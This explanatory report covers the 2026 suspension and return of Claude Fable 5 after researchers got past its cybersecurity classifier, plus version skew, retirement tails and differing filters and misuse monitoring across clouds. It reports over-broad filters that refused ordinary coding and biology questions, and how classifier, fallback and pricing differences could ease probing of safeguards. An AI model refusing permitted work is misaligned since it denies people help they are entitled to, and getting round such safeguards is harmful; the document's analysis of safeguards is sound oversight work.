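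The two sides were already disputing the military's use of Claude, which made the motive harder to judge. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that Dean Ball, who works on AI policy and once worked in the Trump administration, was unsure how to interpret the order.

Anthropic considered the flaw minor. In its tests, the less capable models Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities when given the same task. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over bypasses this narrow, no leading developer could release a new model.

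Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It called what the Amazon researchers had obtained routine defensive work, while *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, called it information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Both descriptions could fit the same output, because defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw. The comparison with weaker models is harder to dismiss. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same code, keeping attackers away from Fable 5 does little to stop them from getting it. However, the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5. Anthropic also judged that their method unlocked none of the model's more dangerous abilities, and outsiders cannot easily check that without knowing the method.

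### The new classifier

Fable 5's original cybersecurity classifiers deliberately blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic sets the boundary well short of clearly dangerous requests, so that someone who gets slightly past it still gets only harmless answers. It gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin than any earlier model. Anthropic believed the Amazon researchers had got into this margin but not beyond it.

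During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train an improved classifier aimed at the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may give some information, but the company says it is too little to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

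The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had little reason to be generous, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the praise also covered the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order.

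The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic gave no figure for variations on it. Anthropic also did not say how much more often the new classifier flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which is its main drawback. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users complained that it had become more restrictive about code and refused basic biology questions. The complaints about code are consistent with the new classifier's behavior. Those about biology probably concerned an older filter, since Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

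Anthropic did not publish when it finished the classifier. The 19-day suspension included training, government testing and negotiation, so it is only an upper limit on how long the repair took. On June 26, before the full suspension ended, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 by Bove's count. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so the government evidently cared at least as much about who was using the model as about its filters.

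Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 in a letter to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

### The return, route by route

Anthropic announced on June 30 that Fable 5 would return to its own apps, API and programming tools the next day. It promised to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". The table gives the best available date for each route, and the hour in Eastern time where it is known.

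| Route | Withdrawal | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | Notice at 8:50 p.m. on June 12 | July 1, hour uncertain |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 9:26 p.m. on June 12 | Partly working by 2:50 a.m. on July 1 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | No separate date | No date |
| Google Cloud | No date | No date; promised "soon" around June 30 |
| Microsoft Foundry | No date | No date |
| GitHub Copilot | June 12 | July 1 |
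| OpenRouter, a relay | June 12 | No date |
| Eden AI, a relay | No date | July 1 |

Fable 5 may have come back on Bedrock before it came back on Anthropic's own services, although Anthropic's wording suggests the opposite. Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, reports in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it sent the model a request through Bedrock at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on July 1 and got an answer.

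Classmethod's test took place at 11:50 p.m. on June 30 in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based. It is less clear when Anthropic's own services returned. Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today July 3 2026* (2026) gives 3:31 p.m. Eastern time on July 1, more than 12 hours after the test. But Bove's article, published at 12:20 p.m. that day, already described access as restored, so 3:31 p.m. may be when the return was announced. Whichever route came back first, the two were probably restored within about a day of each other.

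Claude Fable 5 was only partly back on Bedrock at the time of the test. Bedrock customers can call a model through a profile, which determines the regions that may handle the request. The US profile worked and could send requests to Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. Bedrock also listed the model as active in Ireland and Tokyo, for a total of five regions. On June 10, Classmethod had found it only in Virginia and Stockholm, and Stockholm was not among the five.

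The global profile existed, but Classmethod's requests to it failed. Three attempts from Virginia returned an internal server error, and a request from Tokyo returned a message about data retention. Fable 5 requires customers to let some of their data be retained, so the Tokyo failure may have come from a setting in Classmethod's account. Classmethod could not determine what caused either error.

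Bedrock Mantle, a newer endpoint that accepts requests in Anthropic's own format, returned a model-not-found error in all five regions. Classmethod had not tried Mantle in June, so it is unclear whether Mantle was late in restoring the model or had never offered it. Either way, two programs calling the same model on the same cloud could get different results that day, depending on the profile or endpoint in their code.

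The test also did not check whether Bedrock had the new classifier. Classmethod only asked the model to confirm its name, and took its information about the classifier from Anthropic's announcement. The terms on which the government had lifted the order gave Amazon a strong reason to install the classifier before restoring the model. Even without knowing the bypass, an outsider could look for indirect evidence by sending the same harmless coding requests to several routes. A route without the new classifier should block fewer of them.

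There is no public date for Fable 5's return to Google Cloud. In a forum post about Claude Sonnet 5, which reached its platform on June 30, Google Cloud told customers that Fable 5 would "be returning soon". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's launch on June 9 but neither its withdrawal nor its return. The next entry for a Fable model is Fable 5.1, on September 1. The notes also record the retirement of two preview image models on July 17, so Google does use them to announce model removals.

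Microsoft published no return date for Fable 5 on Foundry either. It made Claude generally available there on June 29, during the suspension. Although Anthropic runs the model on Foundry, it grouped Foundry with the other clouds and did not promise the same return date as for its own services. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports only that access for customers of all three clouds "followed soon after" July 1. Amazon confirmed in an undated post that Fable 5 was back on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS.

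Some companies further down the supply chain from Anthropic offered Fable 5 again on the first day of its return. GitHub announced on X on July 1 that it had re-enabled the model in Copilot, according to a copy of the post from traeai (2026). Eden AI resells access to many models, and its *Claude Fable 5 Is Back* (2026) advertised Fable 5 as available from the same date. An extra company in the chain evidently need not add days of delay when it only has to re-enable a model.

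There is a date for the model's withdrawal from OpenRouter, a larger relay, but not for its return. thinkBOLD's *Claude Fable 5 Status* describes a monitor that called the model every five minutes through both Anthropic's API and OpenRouter, and still found it suspended around June 20. This result, Anthropic's own account and a later Claude system prompt all contradict several websites that reported a return on June 18 with nationality checks. The system prompt, quoted by Willison (2026), gives the return date as July 1.

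### The biology update of August 7

Five weeks after the return, Anthropic changed another of Fable 5's filters, this time to make it less strict. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon. Users who asked about a lab result or a symptom often got an answer from a less capable model instead.

To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted from blocked content, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% "across our product surfaces" in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular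 design still fall back to another model, Claude Opus 5.

The 85% is an overall figure, and individual products can differ from it even if they all get the same classifier at the same time. Suppose everyday health questions make up 90% of blocked biology questions on one product but only 40% on another, which is used mostly by researchers. If the new classifier lets through all the everyday questions and none of the others, fallbacks fall by 90% on the first product and 40% on the second. Someone comparing the two could wrongly conclude that the second product got the update late.

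Anthropic's announcement does not mention Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry, so it is unclear when cloud customers got the new filter. A route that received the August classifier late would have gone on blocking harmless questions from patients and students, with no added risk of misuse. A delay in July would have been riskier, because a route without that month's classifier would have let through requests that Anthropic wanted to block.

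### An outage in place of exposure

When a flawed model is withdrawn, customers on each route wait for the repair without the model instead of using it with the flaw. Suppose Anthropic had left Fable 5 running and installed the new classifier on its own services on July 1. Those services would have had the flaw for 22 days from the launch on June 9. A cloud that got the classifier 14 days later, the upper figure for Bedrock in the 2025 routing fault, would have had it for 36 days. The withdrawal ended the exposure on both after about 3 days. With the same repair dates, the outage lasted 19 days on Anthropic's services and would have lasted 33 on the slower cloud. Anthropic could probably have installed the classifier sooner if it had not needed the government's permission to bring the model back, so this comparison somewhat overstates the exposure that the withdrawal prevented.

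An outage also puts more pressure on a slow operator than a missing filter does. Customers notice at once when a model stops answering, and they complain or move to a competitor. They are unlikely to notice a missing filter, particularly one that would mostly have got in their way.

The withdrawal cut exposure through Fable 5 to zero wherever the suspension took effect, but Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available throughout. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone could still get what the Amazon researchers had obtained from those other models. The withdrawal would have improved safety far more if the flaw had unlocked something only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic has since begun work with the cloud companies on a severity scale that accounts for this difference.

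The withdrawal stopped all legitimate use of the model for nearly three weeks. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it, and customers still had the older models they had been using the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had built into their systems over a year would do much more damage.

A less drastic option would have been to block all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 until the new classifier was ready, much as Anthropic had done with biology at launch. The model would have stayed available for most other work, although many programmers would have been switched to Opus 4.8. But this would not have satisfied an order based on nationality, and it would have required changing the filters on every route, which can cause delays.

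A developer could combine the two approaches by withdrawing the model only from routes that do not yet have the fix. Customers on a fast route would then lose little or no service, and a slow route would stay closed until the fix arrived, so nobody could use the unrepaired model there. On a cloud-operated route, the cloud company must be willing to cut off its own paying customers at the developer's request. Amazon did so within hours in June, but a government order backed that request.

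## How far do model versions differ between clouds and regions?

The withdrawal of Fable 5 was an emergency, but operators retire most model versions on timetables they publish months ahead. Anthropic, Amazon and Google each keep their own timetable. The easiest way to measure version skew is to compare their dates for the same version, which shows how long one company planned to keep selling it after another had dropped it. These dates are plans, so they don't prove that a model became unavailable on the day, but they cover many more models than the incidents do.

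### Lifecycle states and notice periods

Anthropic defines four states for a Claude model. An active model has full support, while a legacy model no longer receives updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic recommends a replacement and sets a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic doesn't seem to use the legacy state much, since its current table lists every model as active, deprecated or retired. A customer therefore can't tell from the table when a model stops getting updates.

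A model on Bedrock is Active, Legacy or End-of-Life. Legacy is closer to what Anthropic calls deprecated, because the model still works but has an end date. A customer who hears that a Claude model is "legacy" therefore needs to know which company is using the word. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, new customers can't use a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity.

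The notice periods differ too. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Under its older policy, AWS keeps a model on Bedrock for at least a year, including at least six months as a Legacy model. If the model's end date falls after February 1, 2026, the last three months or more are "public extended access", when active users can keep using the model but its developer may charge them more. For models launched since September 7, 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the notice at six months for most and 45 days for the rest. Google Cloud has also usually given six months' notice for Claude models.

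AWS sets no minimum period for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model on Bedrock. The model instead follows OpenAI's own lifecycle terms, including its notice period and its exceptions for safety or compliance. GPT-6 Astra, also on Bedrock, will stay until at least September 8, 2027, and customers will get at least six months' notice before its end date, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI found a serious flaw in both models, its terms would presumably let it retire GPT-6.1 Sol from Bedrock early, whereas Astra's terms mention no such exception. The difference may matter less in an emergency, since Amazon cut off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order even though that model came under the policy with the one-year minimum.

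### Retirement tails

The *retirement tail* is the time an old version stays available elsewhere after the developer withdraws it from its own service. The table compares Anthropic's retirement dates with those in Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and on AWS's lifecycle pages. The Bedrock dates for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Opus 4 come from the May 2026 edition of AWS's *Model lifecycle*. The numbers in brackets are days after Anthropic's date, and a minus sign means the cloud planned to retire the model first.

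| Model | Anthropic's API | Google Cloud | Last Bedrock region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | July 21, 2025 | No date listed | November 27, 2026 (494) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both versions | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 (114) | November 13, 2026 (381) |
| Claude 3 Opus | January 5, 2026 | August 1, 2025 (−157) | No date listed |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | February 19, 2026 | July 5, 2026 (136) | June 19, 2026 (120) |
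| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 | May 11, 2026 (81) | November 13, 2026 (267) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | April 20, 2026 | August 23, 2026 (125) | November 27, 2026 (221) |
| Claude Opus 4 | June 15, 2026 | No date listed | May 31, 2026 (−15) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | June 15, 2026 | No date listed | October 14, 2026 (121) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 | No date listed | January 8, 2027 (156) |
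| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 30, 2026 | No date listed | April 8, 2027 (129) |

Eight of the nine Bedrock retirement dates fall at least 120 days after Anthropic's. Under these schedules, a Bedrock customer in early December 2026 could still call Opus 4.1, which Anthropic had retired four months earlier, and Sonnet 4.5, which had left Anthropic's API only days earlier. A customer of Claude Platform on AWS could call neither, because Anthropic runs that service and applies its own retirement dates.

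Two AWS pages give different end dates for the models with the longest tails. *Regional availability by models* gives July 30, 2026 for Claude 3 Sonnet in every region, but the lifecycle page gives November 27 for central Canada. The lifecycle page is probably the better guide, since AWS states there that only its dates apply to Bedrock. If the July date is right, the tail for Claude 3 Sonnet was 374 days rather than 494, and the tails for 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet would fall to 275 and 161 days. Customers can instead ask Bedrock's API for a model's state in the region they use.

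A tail can come from a cloud giving notice later than the developer, from a longer notice period, or from both. Let s be the number of days from the developer's retirement notice to the cloud's, n_c the cloud's notice period and n_d the developer's. The length of the tail is then

T = s + n_c − n_d

On June 5, 2026, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire Opus 4.1. AWS made the model Legacy on July 8 and set an end date 184 days later, which is 156 days after Anthropic's retirement date (33 + 184 − 61). For Sonnet 4, both companies' notice periods began on April 14, 2026, but AWS's end date was still 121 days later than Anthropic's (183 − 62). The difference in notice periods alone therefore accounts for about four months of the gap.

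That difference is fairly new. Anthropic gave users of Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus about six months' notice in 2025, much as AWS does now, but since December 2025 it has given about 60 days. Because AWS still gave six months, models stayed on Bedrock for longer after Anthropic retired them from its own service. AWS has introduced a 45-day notice period for some newer models. If both companies gave notice on the same day, a model with 45 days on Bedrock and 60 on Anthropic's API would leave Bedrock first.

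The longest delays in retiring old models have a different cause. AWS didn't make Claude 3 Haiku a Legacy model in central Canada until October 15, 2026, 238 days after Anthropic's notice, and then gave customers there only 43 days to replace it. Customers in the other regions that were last to lose old Claude models got 31 or 34 days, so the regions that kept the models longest had the least notice. These periods seem to conflict with the six-month minimum on the same page, unless AWS was counting from its notices in other regions.

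A model's withdrawal dates can differ more between Bedrock regions than between two companies. AWS planned to withdraw the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Zurich on June 1, 2026, from Tokyo and Sydney on July 30, and from Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore on November 13. The gap between Zurich and Singapore is 165 days, compared with 114 days between Anthropic and Google Cloud for the same model.

Products built on a cloud service can also keep offering a model after its developer retires it. Soracom, which sells connectivity and software for networked devices, let customers use Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its automation tool Flux. It planned to end support for the model on March 1, 2026, and referred customers to Bedrock's lifecycle page for the reason. Anthropic had retired the model 124 days before that date.

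A cloud can also retire a model before its developer does. Google Cloud planned to retire Claude 3 Opus on August 1, 2025, with only 32 days' notice, although Anthropic kept it on its own API for another five months. AWS announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4 on October 1, 2025, more than six months before Anthropic did, and set an end date 15 days earlier than Anthropic's.

### What a tail means for safety

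A cloud can offer a repaired model on the day of its release and still sell the old one for another year. This retirement tail is separate from patch latency, but it affects the customer's own delay because it sets how long they can put off switching.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, show how versions can differ between clouds. Sonnet 4.6 reached Bedrock on February 17, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Anthropic apparently released it on its own service the same day, since it promises to keep the model until at least February 17, 2027, and sets such dates a year after release. If, hypothetically, Sonnet 4.6 had fixed a dangerous flaw in 4.5, the patch latency on Bedrock would have been zero. But a customer who never switched voluntarily could have kept the flawed model for 286 days on Anthropic's API and 415 days on Bedrock.

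An old model version that is still in use keeps its old weights, but an improved classifier can still protect the people who use it. Neither Anthropic nor AWS promises on its lifecycle page to keep making such improvements until the model's end date. AWS describes an Active model as one that the developer "is actively working on", which suggests that work on a Legacy model may stop, although the phrase could refer only to the model itself and not its classifiers. A long tail of old versions therefore doesn't show that their safeguards are out of date.

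The old model may also have no serious flaws. Anthropic describes its newer models as safer, but it says it retires old ones to free capacity for new releases, and it lists safety risks among the drawbacks of retiring models. An old model is less worrying for many kinds of deliberate misuse because it is less capable than its replacement. But people have had longer to find ways around its safeguards, and a flaw in its advice on medicines, for example, can do harm even if the model is not very capable.

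AWS's restrictions on Legacy models reduce the danger further. Someone looking for the weakest route can't open a new Bedrock account and start using Opus 4.1. They would need an existing customer's access, directly or through a product or relay. Developers may also charge higher prices in the last months, which encourages customers to move. The remaining users are therefore mostly businesses with working applications, which are more likely to be harmed by an old flaw than to exploit it. Customers can sometimes keep access after the end date, because AWS allows them to arrange it privately with the developer.

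### Pinning a version or upgrading automatically

Many customers choose to stay on an old version even when a patched one is available. On Microsoft's cloud, Azure, customers decide how to handle new versions when they set up a deployment, which is a named connection to a model that their programs call. Standard deployments of OpenAI models have three settings: upgrade when Azure adopts a new default version, upgrade when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically.

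The settings can produce very different delays. Suppose OpenAI releases a repaired version on day 0, Azure makes it the default on day 30, and the old version retires on day 365. A deployment that follows the default gets the repair on day 30, and one that upgrades on expiry gets it on day 365. A deployment with automatic upgrades switched off never gets it and stops working on day 365, unless someone upgrades it by hand. Any of these customers could also have created a new deployment with the repaired version on day 0.

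Changing the default has the same effect as moving an alias, so Microsoft can repair every deployment that follows the default without customers editing their code. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. This gives customers time to prepare, but it also delays the repair for those who wait for the automatic upgrade. Microsoft keeps the previous major version available until its retirement, so customers can go back if the new one causes trouble.

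Microsoft's scheduled upgrades go ahead even in regions that don't yet have the new version. In Microsoft's example, its engineers would install the new version in Japan East as part of the upgrade from an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This prevents a region from staying behind just because it lacks the new version. But customers who must keep their data in that region may have no chance to test the new version before their application starts using it.

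There are good reasons for *pinning*, or staying on a chosen version. A company that has tested a model on thousands of its own insurance claims knows roughly how often the model makes mistakes, and a new version can change the results even if it is better overall. Microsoft recommends automatic updates for customers in the early stages of testing, but describes manual control as a way for later users to check their application's behaviour before upgrading. Pinning also protects customers from bad updates, such as the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Researchers also need the same model to repeat an experiment.

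A new version can also break a program. Many developers set a parameter called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onward return an error if a program sets temperature to anything but its default value. A customer moving from Sonnet 4.5 to the recommended replacement, Sonnet 5.5, may therefore have to rewrite part of their program and test it again. This extra engineering work gives customers a reason to postpone the move, even if the new model is safer.

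The case against pinning is that known flaws in the weights stay in the application. Bypasses for an old model can circulate for months, and the customer's original tests won't cover attacks devised later. Stable behaviour can also be unsafe, as when an application gives the same bad advice every day.

Pinning works best for customers who keep testing. They can stay on their current version while they run the new one on the same test cases, and switch once the results are acceptable. If a customer relies only on the setting that upgrades on expiry, the application keeps every flaw in the old weights for as long as possible and then switches to a version that nobody at the company has tested. Turning automatic upgrades off risks an outage when the old version is retired, but an outage at least makes someone look at the application.

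For a small application with nobody to test it, following the default version is probably safer than pinning, because a pinned version keeps every flaw until its retirement date. A hospital with a tested system has more to lose from an unexpected change, so it should usually pin, as long as someone there is responsible for moving to repaired versions.

### New versions in different regions

When a fix comes as a new model snapshot, its patch latency in a region is the time between the snapshot's first launch anywhere and its launch in that region. Launch dates therefore give some evidence of how long such fixes would take to arrive, although an operator might move faster for an urgent repair.

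New models often start in a few regions. AWS's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives July 13, 2026 as the launch date of Sol, the largest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Classmethod's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna Are Now Supported on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that, a day later, Sol was available in Virginia and Ohio, while the smaller Terra and Luna were also in Oregon. Fable 5 likewise returned to only five Bedrock regions at first. For GPT-5.6, Bedrock also accepted at most 272,000 tokens at a time, a lower limit than in OpenAI's own documentation.

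Amazon makes most models more widely available by forwarding requests between regions, which it calls cross-region inference. A prefix on the model ID selects either global routing or geographic routing, which keeps requests within an area such as the European Union or Japan. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* explains that Amazon offers newer Claude models through cross-region inference, and that a request for one fails if the model ID has no prefix.

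For customers without restrictions on their data, this greatly reduces differences between regions. Someone in São Paulo can use a new model as soon as global routing covers it there, even if the servers are in Virginia. Customers who must keep their data in one country or area can still lack access to the newest models. In autumn 2026, AWS's regional list showed Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5 in Tokyo only with global routing. The newest Sonnet model available there with geographic routing was 4.6, which had come out in February. If Sonnet 5 or 5.5 had fixed a flaw in the model's weights, a company that had to keep its data in the area would have had to wait or choose a different kind of Claude model.

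Other models had different gaps. Customers in Tokyo could use Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with geographic routing, and customers in Frankfurt could use all three 5.5 models that way. But Fable 5.1 was available in Frankfurt only with global routing, so a company that had to keep its data in the EU couldn't use it there. Data-protection rules can therefore limit which versions a customer can use. A newer model may also have different routing options from the one it replaces.

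### Government and sovereign clouds

US government agencies and their contractors often use separate clouds with stricter security rules. Amazon's is AWS GovCloud, which has an eastern and a western region. Several models have arrived there weeks or months after their commercial launch.

| Model | Commercial Bedrock | GovCloud | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | July 7, 2025 | 133 days |
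| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | By July 14, 2026 | August 24, 2026 | At least 41 days |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | August 11, 2026 | November 4, 2026 | 85 days |

The dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, and the August date for Terra and Luna comes from AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS's regional list did not include Sol, the largest model in the family, in GovCloud.

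OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Cyber for security work and offers it only to approved customers, through a programme called Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced it for commercial customers in August. Schock's *OpenAI bringt Cyber-KI Daybreak Red in die AWS GovCloud* (2026) reports that it reached the eastern GovCloud region on November 4. By November 25, approved customers could also use it through routing between the GovCloud regions, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds GPT-5.6 Cyber access in AWS GovCloud (US)* (2026). On December 1, less than four weeks after GPT-5.6 Cyber reached the government region, OpenAI announced the model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, for eligible AWS customers.

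GovCloud can also skip a version. AWS's regional list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 in GovCloud but not Sonnet 4.6. If 4.6 had fixed a flaw in 4.5, GovCloud customers who stayed with Sonnet would have had to wait for Sonnet 5, which came out 133 days after 4.6. Getting a new model also takes more work in GovCloud, because the customer has to accept its licence in a linked commercial AWS account and then enable the model in the GovCloud account.

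A government region can get a model before a large commercial one, though. AWS (2026) made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 available in its western GovCloud region on June 3. Its large commercial region in Virginia got the model on June 11, according to a later AWS announcement. Other commercial regions already had it by then, but the example shows that AWS can include a government region early in a launch.

It is hard to tell from launch dates how much of the usual delay comes from security authorisation. Under FedRAMP, the main US programme for authorising cloud services for government use, an authorisation applies to a service that assessors have examined, so an operator may have to document a substantial change or have it reviewed before introducing it. A new classifier or model could require more of this work than a routine repair. But a shortage of suitable servers or a decision to serve larger markets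 first can also delay a launch.

A new model can evidently reach an authorised service within weeks. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 became available for government work on August 4, 2026 through ChatGPT Enterprise, an OpenAI service with FedRAMP authorisation. That was 20 days before Terra and Luna reached GovCloud. Two services for government customers got models from the same family at different times, so it would be too simple to say that government versions are always late. None of these launches shows how quickly an operator could change a filter on a service that was already authorised.

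Azure's government cloud, unlike its commercial one, does not upgrade a model automatically if the new version isn't available in the same region and type of deployment. A commercial customer can therefore move to the new version on schedule while a government customer with the same setting stays on the old one until Microsoft makes the new one available there. This avoids moving a sensitive application to a region or type of deployment that the customer didn't choose, but it also means that automatic upgrades won't bring a late region up to date.

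Amazon runs a separate European Sovereign Cloud, with a region in Germany, for customers who want stronger European control over their data and systems. AWS's regional list includes Amazon's own Nova Pro and Nova Lite models there but no Claude model, so customers who need that cloud can't use any version of Claude on it through Bedrock.

The company 21Vianet operates Azure in China, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI in Azure AI Foundry Models model versions* refers customers of that service to separate documentation. Microsoft's upgrade rules for its global cloud therefore can't be used to predict when, or whether, a new OpenAI model would reach Azure in China.

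## Do filters and misuse monitoring differ between routes?

Two customers who call the same dated snapshot of Claude through different clouds get the same weights, but they can get different responses to a dangerous request. The route partly determines which filters check the request and who, if anyone, looks for misuse afterwards.

### Filters on each cloud

On a cloud-operated route, a request can pass through filters from Anthropic, from the cloud company and from the customer.

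Anthropic's own classifiers run on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* mentions filters "shipped directly with Anthropic's models", and AWS warns that Fable 5 refuses requests on Bedrock at "materially higher" rates than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists Bedrock and both Google services among the places where programs should expect refusals. None of these sources shows which classifier version each cloud runs, or how soon Amazon and Google install a new one.

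Amazon and Google also run their own filters for images of child sexual abuse. Google's filter checks the images in requests to Claude but not the model's output. Amazon's checks both input and output images, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, though this makes little difference for Claude, which answers in text. Amazon may also review a flagged image and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. When Google blocks a request, it returns a success code with a note about the block, whereas Amazon returns an error. A customer who monitors only error rates would therefore miss blocks on Google Cloud but not on Bedrock. Each company would have to repair any flaw in its own filter, and the repair would not help the other cloud.

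In June 2026, Microsoft told customers to set up their own content filtering for Claude on Foundry, because Foundry had none built in for these models. Anthropic's classifiers still applied. Microsoft does apply default content filters to OpenAI's models on Azure, so a customer who replaced GPT with Claude could lose a layer of protection without noticing. Amazon's general-purpose filters, Bedrock Guardrails, are also optional, and an improvement to any optional filter reaches only the customers who have switched it on.

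The Cyber Verification Program loosens Anthropic's cybersecurity filters for approved customers. On Bedrock, customers must also have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's monitoring system for companies that don't want it to keep their data. Almost everyone in the programme has to accept data retention, so Anthropic mostly loosens the filters for customers whose use someone can monitor.

### Automatic fallback

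When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's servers could automatically pass a blocked request to a fallback model on only two routes, the Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS. The June edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* told customers on Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Foundry to use middleware instead, which is code in the customer's own program that resends the request to another model.

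Amazon's launch announcement could have led Bedrock customers to think that fallback needed no extra code. In a post that covered both of its Claude services but mostly explained how to use Bedrock, AWS wrote that harmful prompts "fall back to receive a response from Opus 4.8 instead". Bedrock customers who relied on this and added no code would have got refusals.

By November 24, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed automatic fallback as a beta feature on the Claude API and the Google Cloud service that Anthropic manages, but no longer mentioned Claude Platform on AWS. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) had announced the Google Cloud service's general availability a month earlier. Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, however, says that customers on Claude Platform on AWS can look up which models may serve as fallbacks by sending the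 setting that turns the feature on. The feature is probably still available there, which would mean that one of the two pages is incomplete.

Bedrock, the Google-managed service and Foundry still needed middleware or the customer's own code. So 168 days after Fable 5's launch, Bedrock still lacked a feature that the Claude API had offered from the start. This doesn't mean that a safety fix would take as long, or that Bedrock was less safe without the feature, since a blocked request stayed blocked.

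A later change to the fallback rules could spread unevenly, though. By default, the automatic system uses the replacement model Anthropic has chosen for each category of refusal, such as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic recommends no replacement when someone tries to extract the model's internal reasoning, so that refusal stands. Middleware instead works through a list of models the customer writes. If Anthropic found that one replacement model gave dangerous answers about biology, it could immediately redirect those requests on its own API, but Bedrock customers would have to edit their lists unless Anthropic and Amazon tightened the filters on the replacement model.

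The price of a refused request may also differ between routes. Anthropic charges for refusals in some categories, including biology, to discourage large-scale probing of its filters, and says it does so on every platform. But AWS says on its Fable 5 page that customers don't pay for requests that the filters block before the model starts work. Either that page is out of date or Bedrock customers can probe the biology filter more cheaply.

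Fallback also makes it harder to compare safeguards by sending the same harmful requests through several clouds. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes a testing tool called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect supports automatic fallback only on Anthropic's own API, and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds it gives a warning and ignores the setting.

Suppose a tester sends the same 200 borderline requests to one model on the Claude API and on Bedrock, and identical classifiers block 60 on each. On the API, a fallback model answers 50 of the blocked requests, so the tester gets 190 answers (95%), compared with 140 (70%) on Bedrock. The filters would look much stricter on Bedrock even though they were the same. To avoid this, the tester could turn fallback off everywhere, use accounts with the same access tier and record which company's filter blocked each request.

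### Who can see misuse

Account monitoring relies on comparing many requests, which the developer normally can't do on a cloud-operated route. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that Amazon puts each developer's models in a separate account that the developer can't access, and that requests stay inside Amazon's network.

The company that operates a route also processes its customers' data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic keeps the results from its safety classifiers even for customers of its own API who have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which it doesn't normally store prompts or answers. So it can notice a sudden rise in blocked biology questions without being able to read them. Amazon could give Anthropic similar counts from Bedrock without sharing any conversations.

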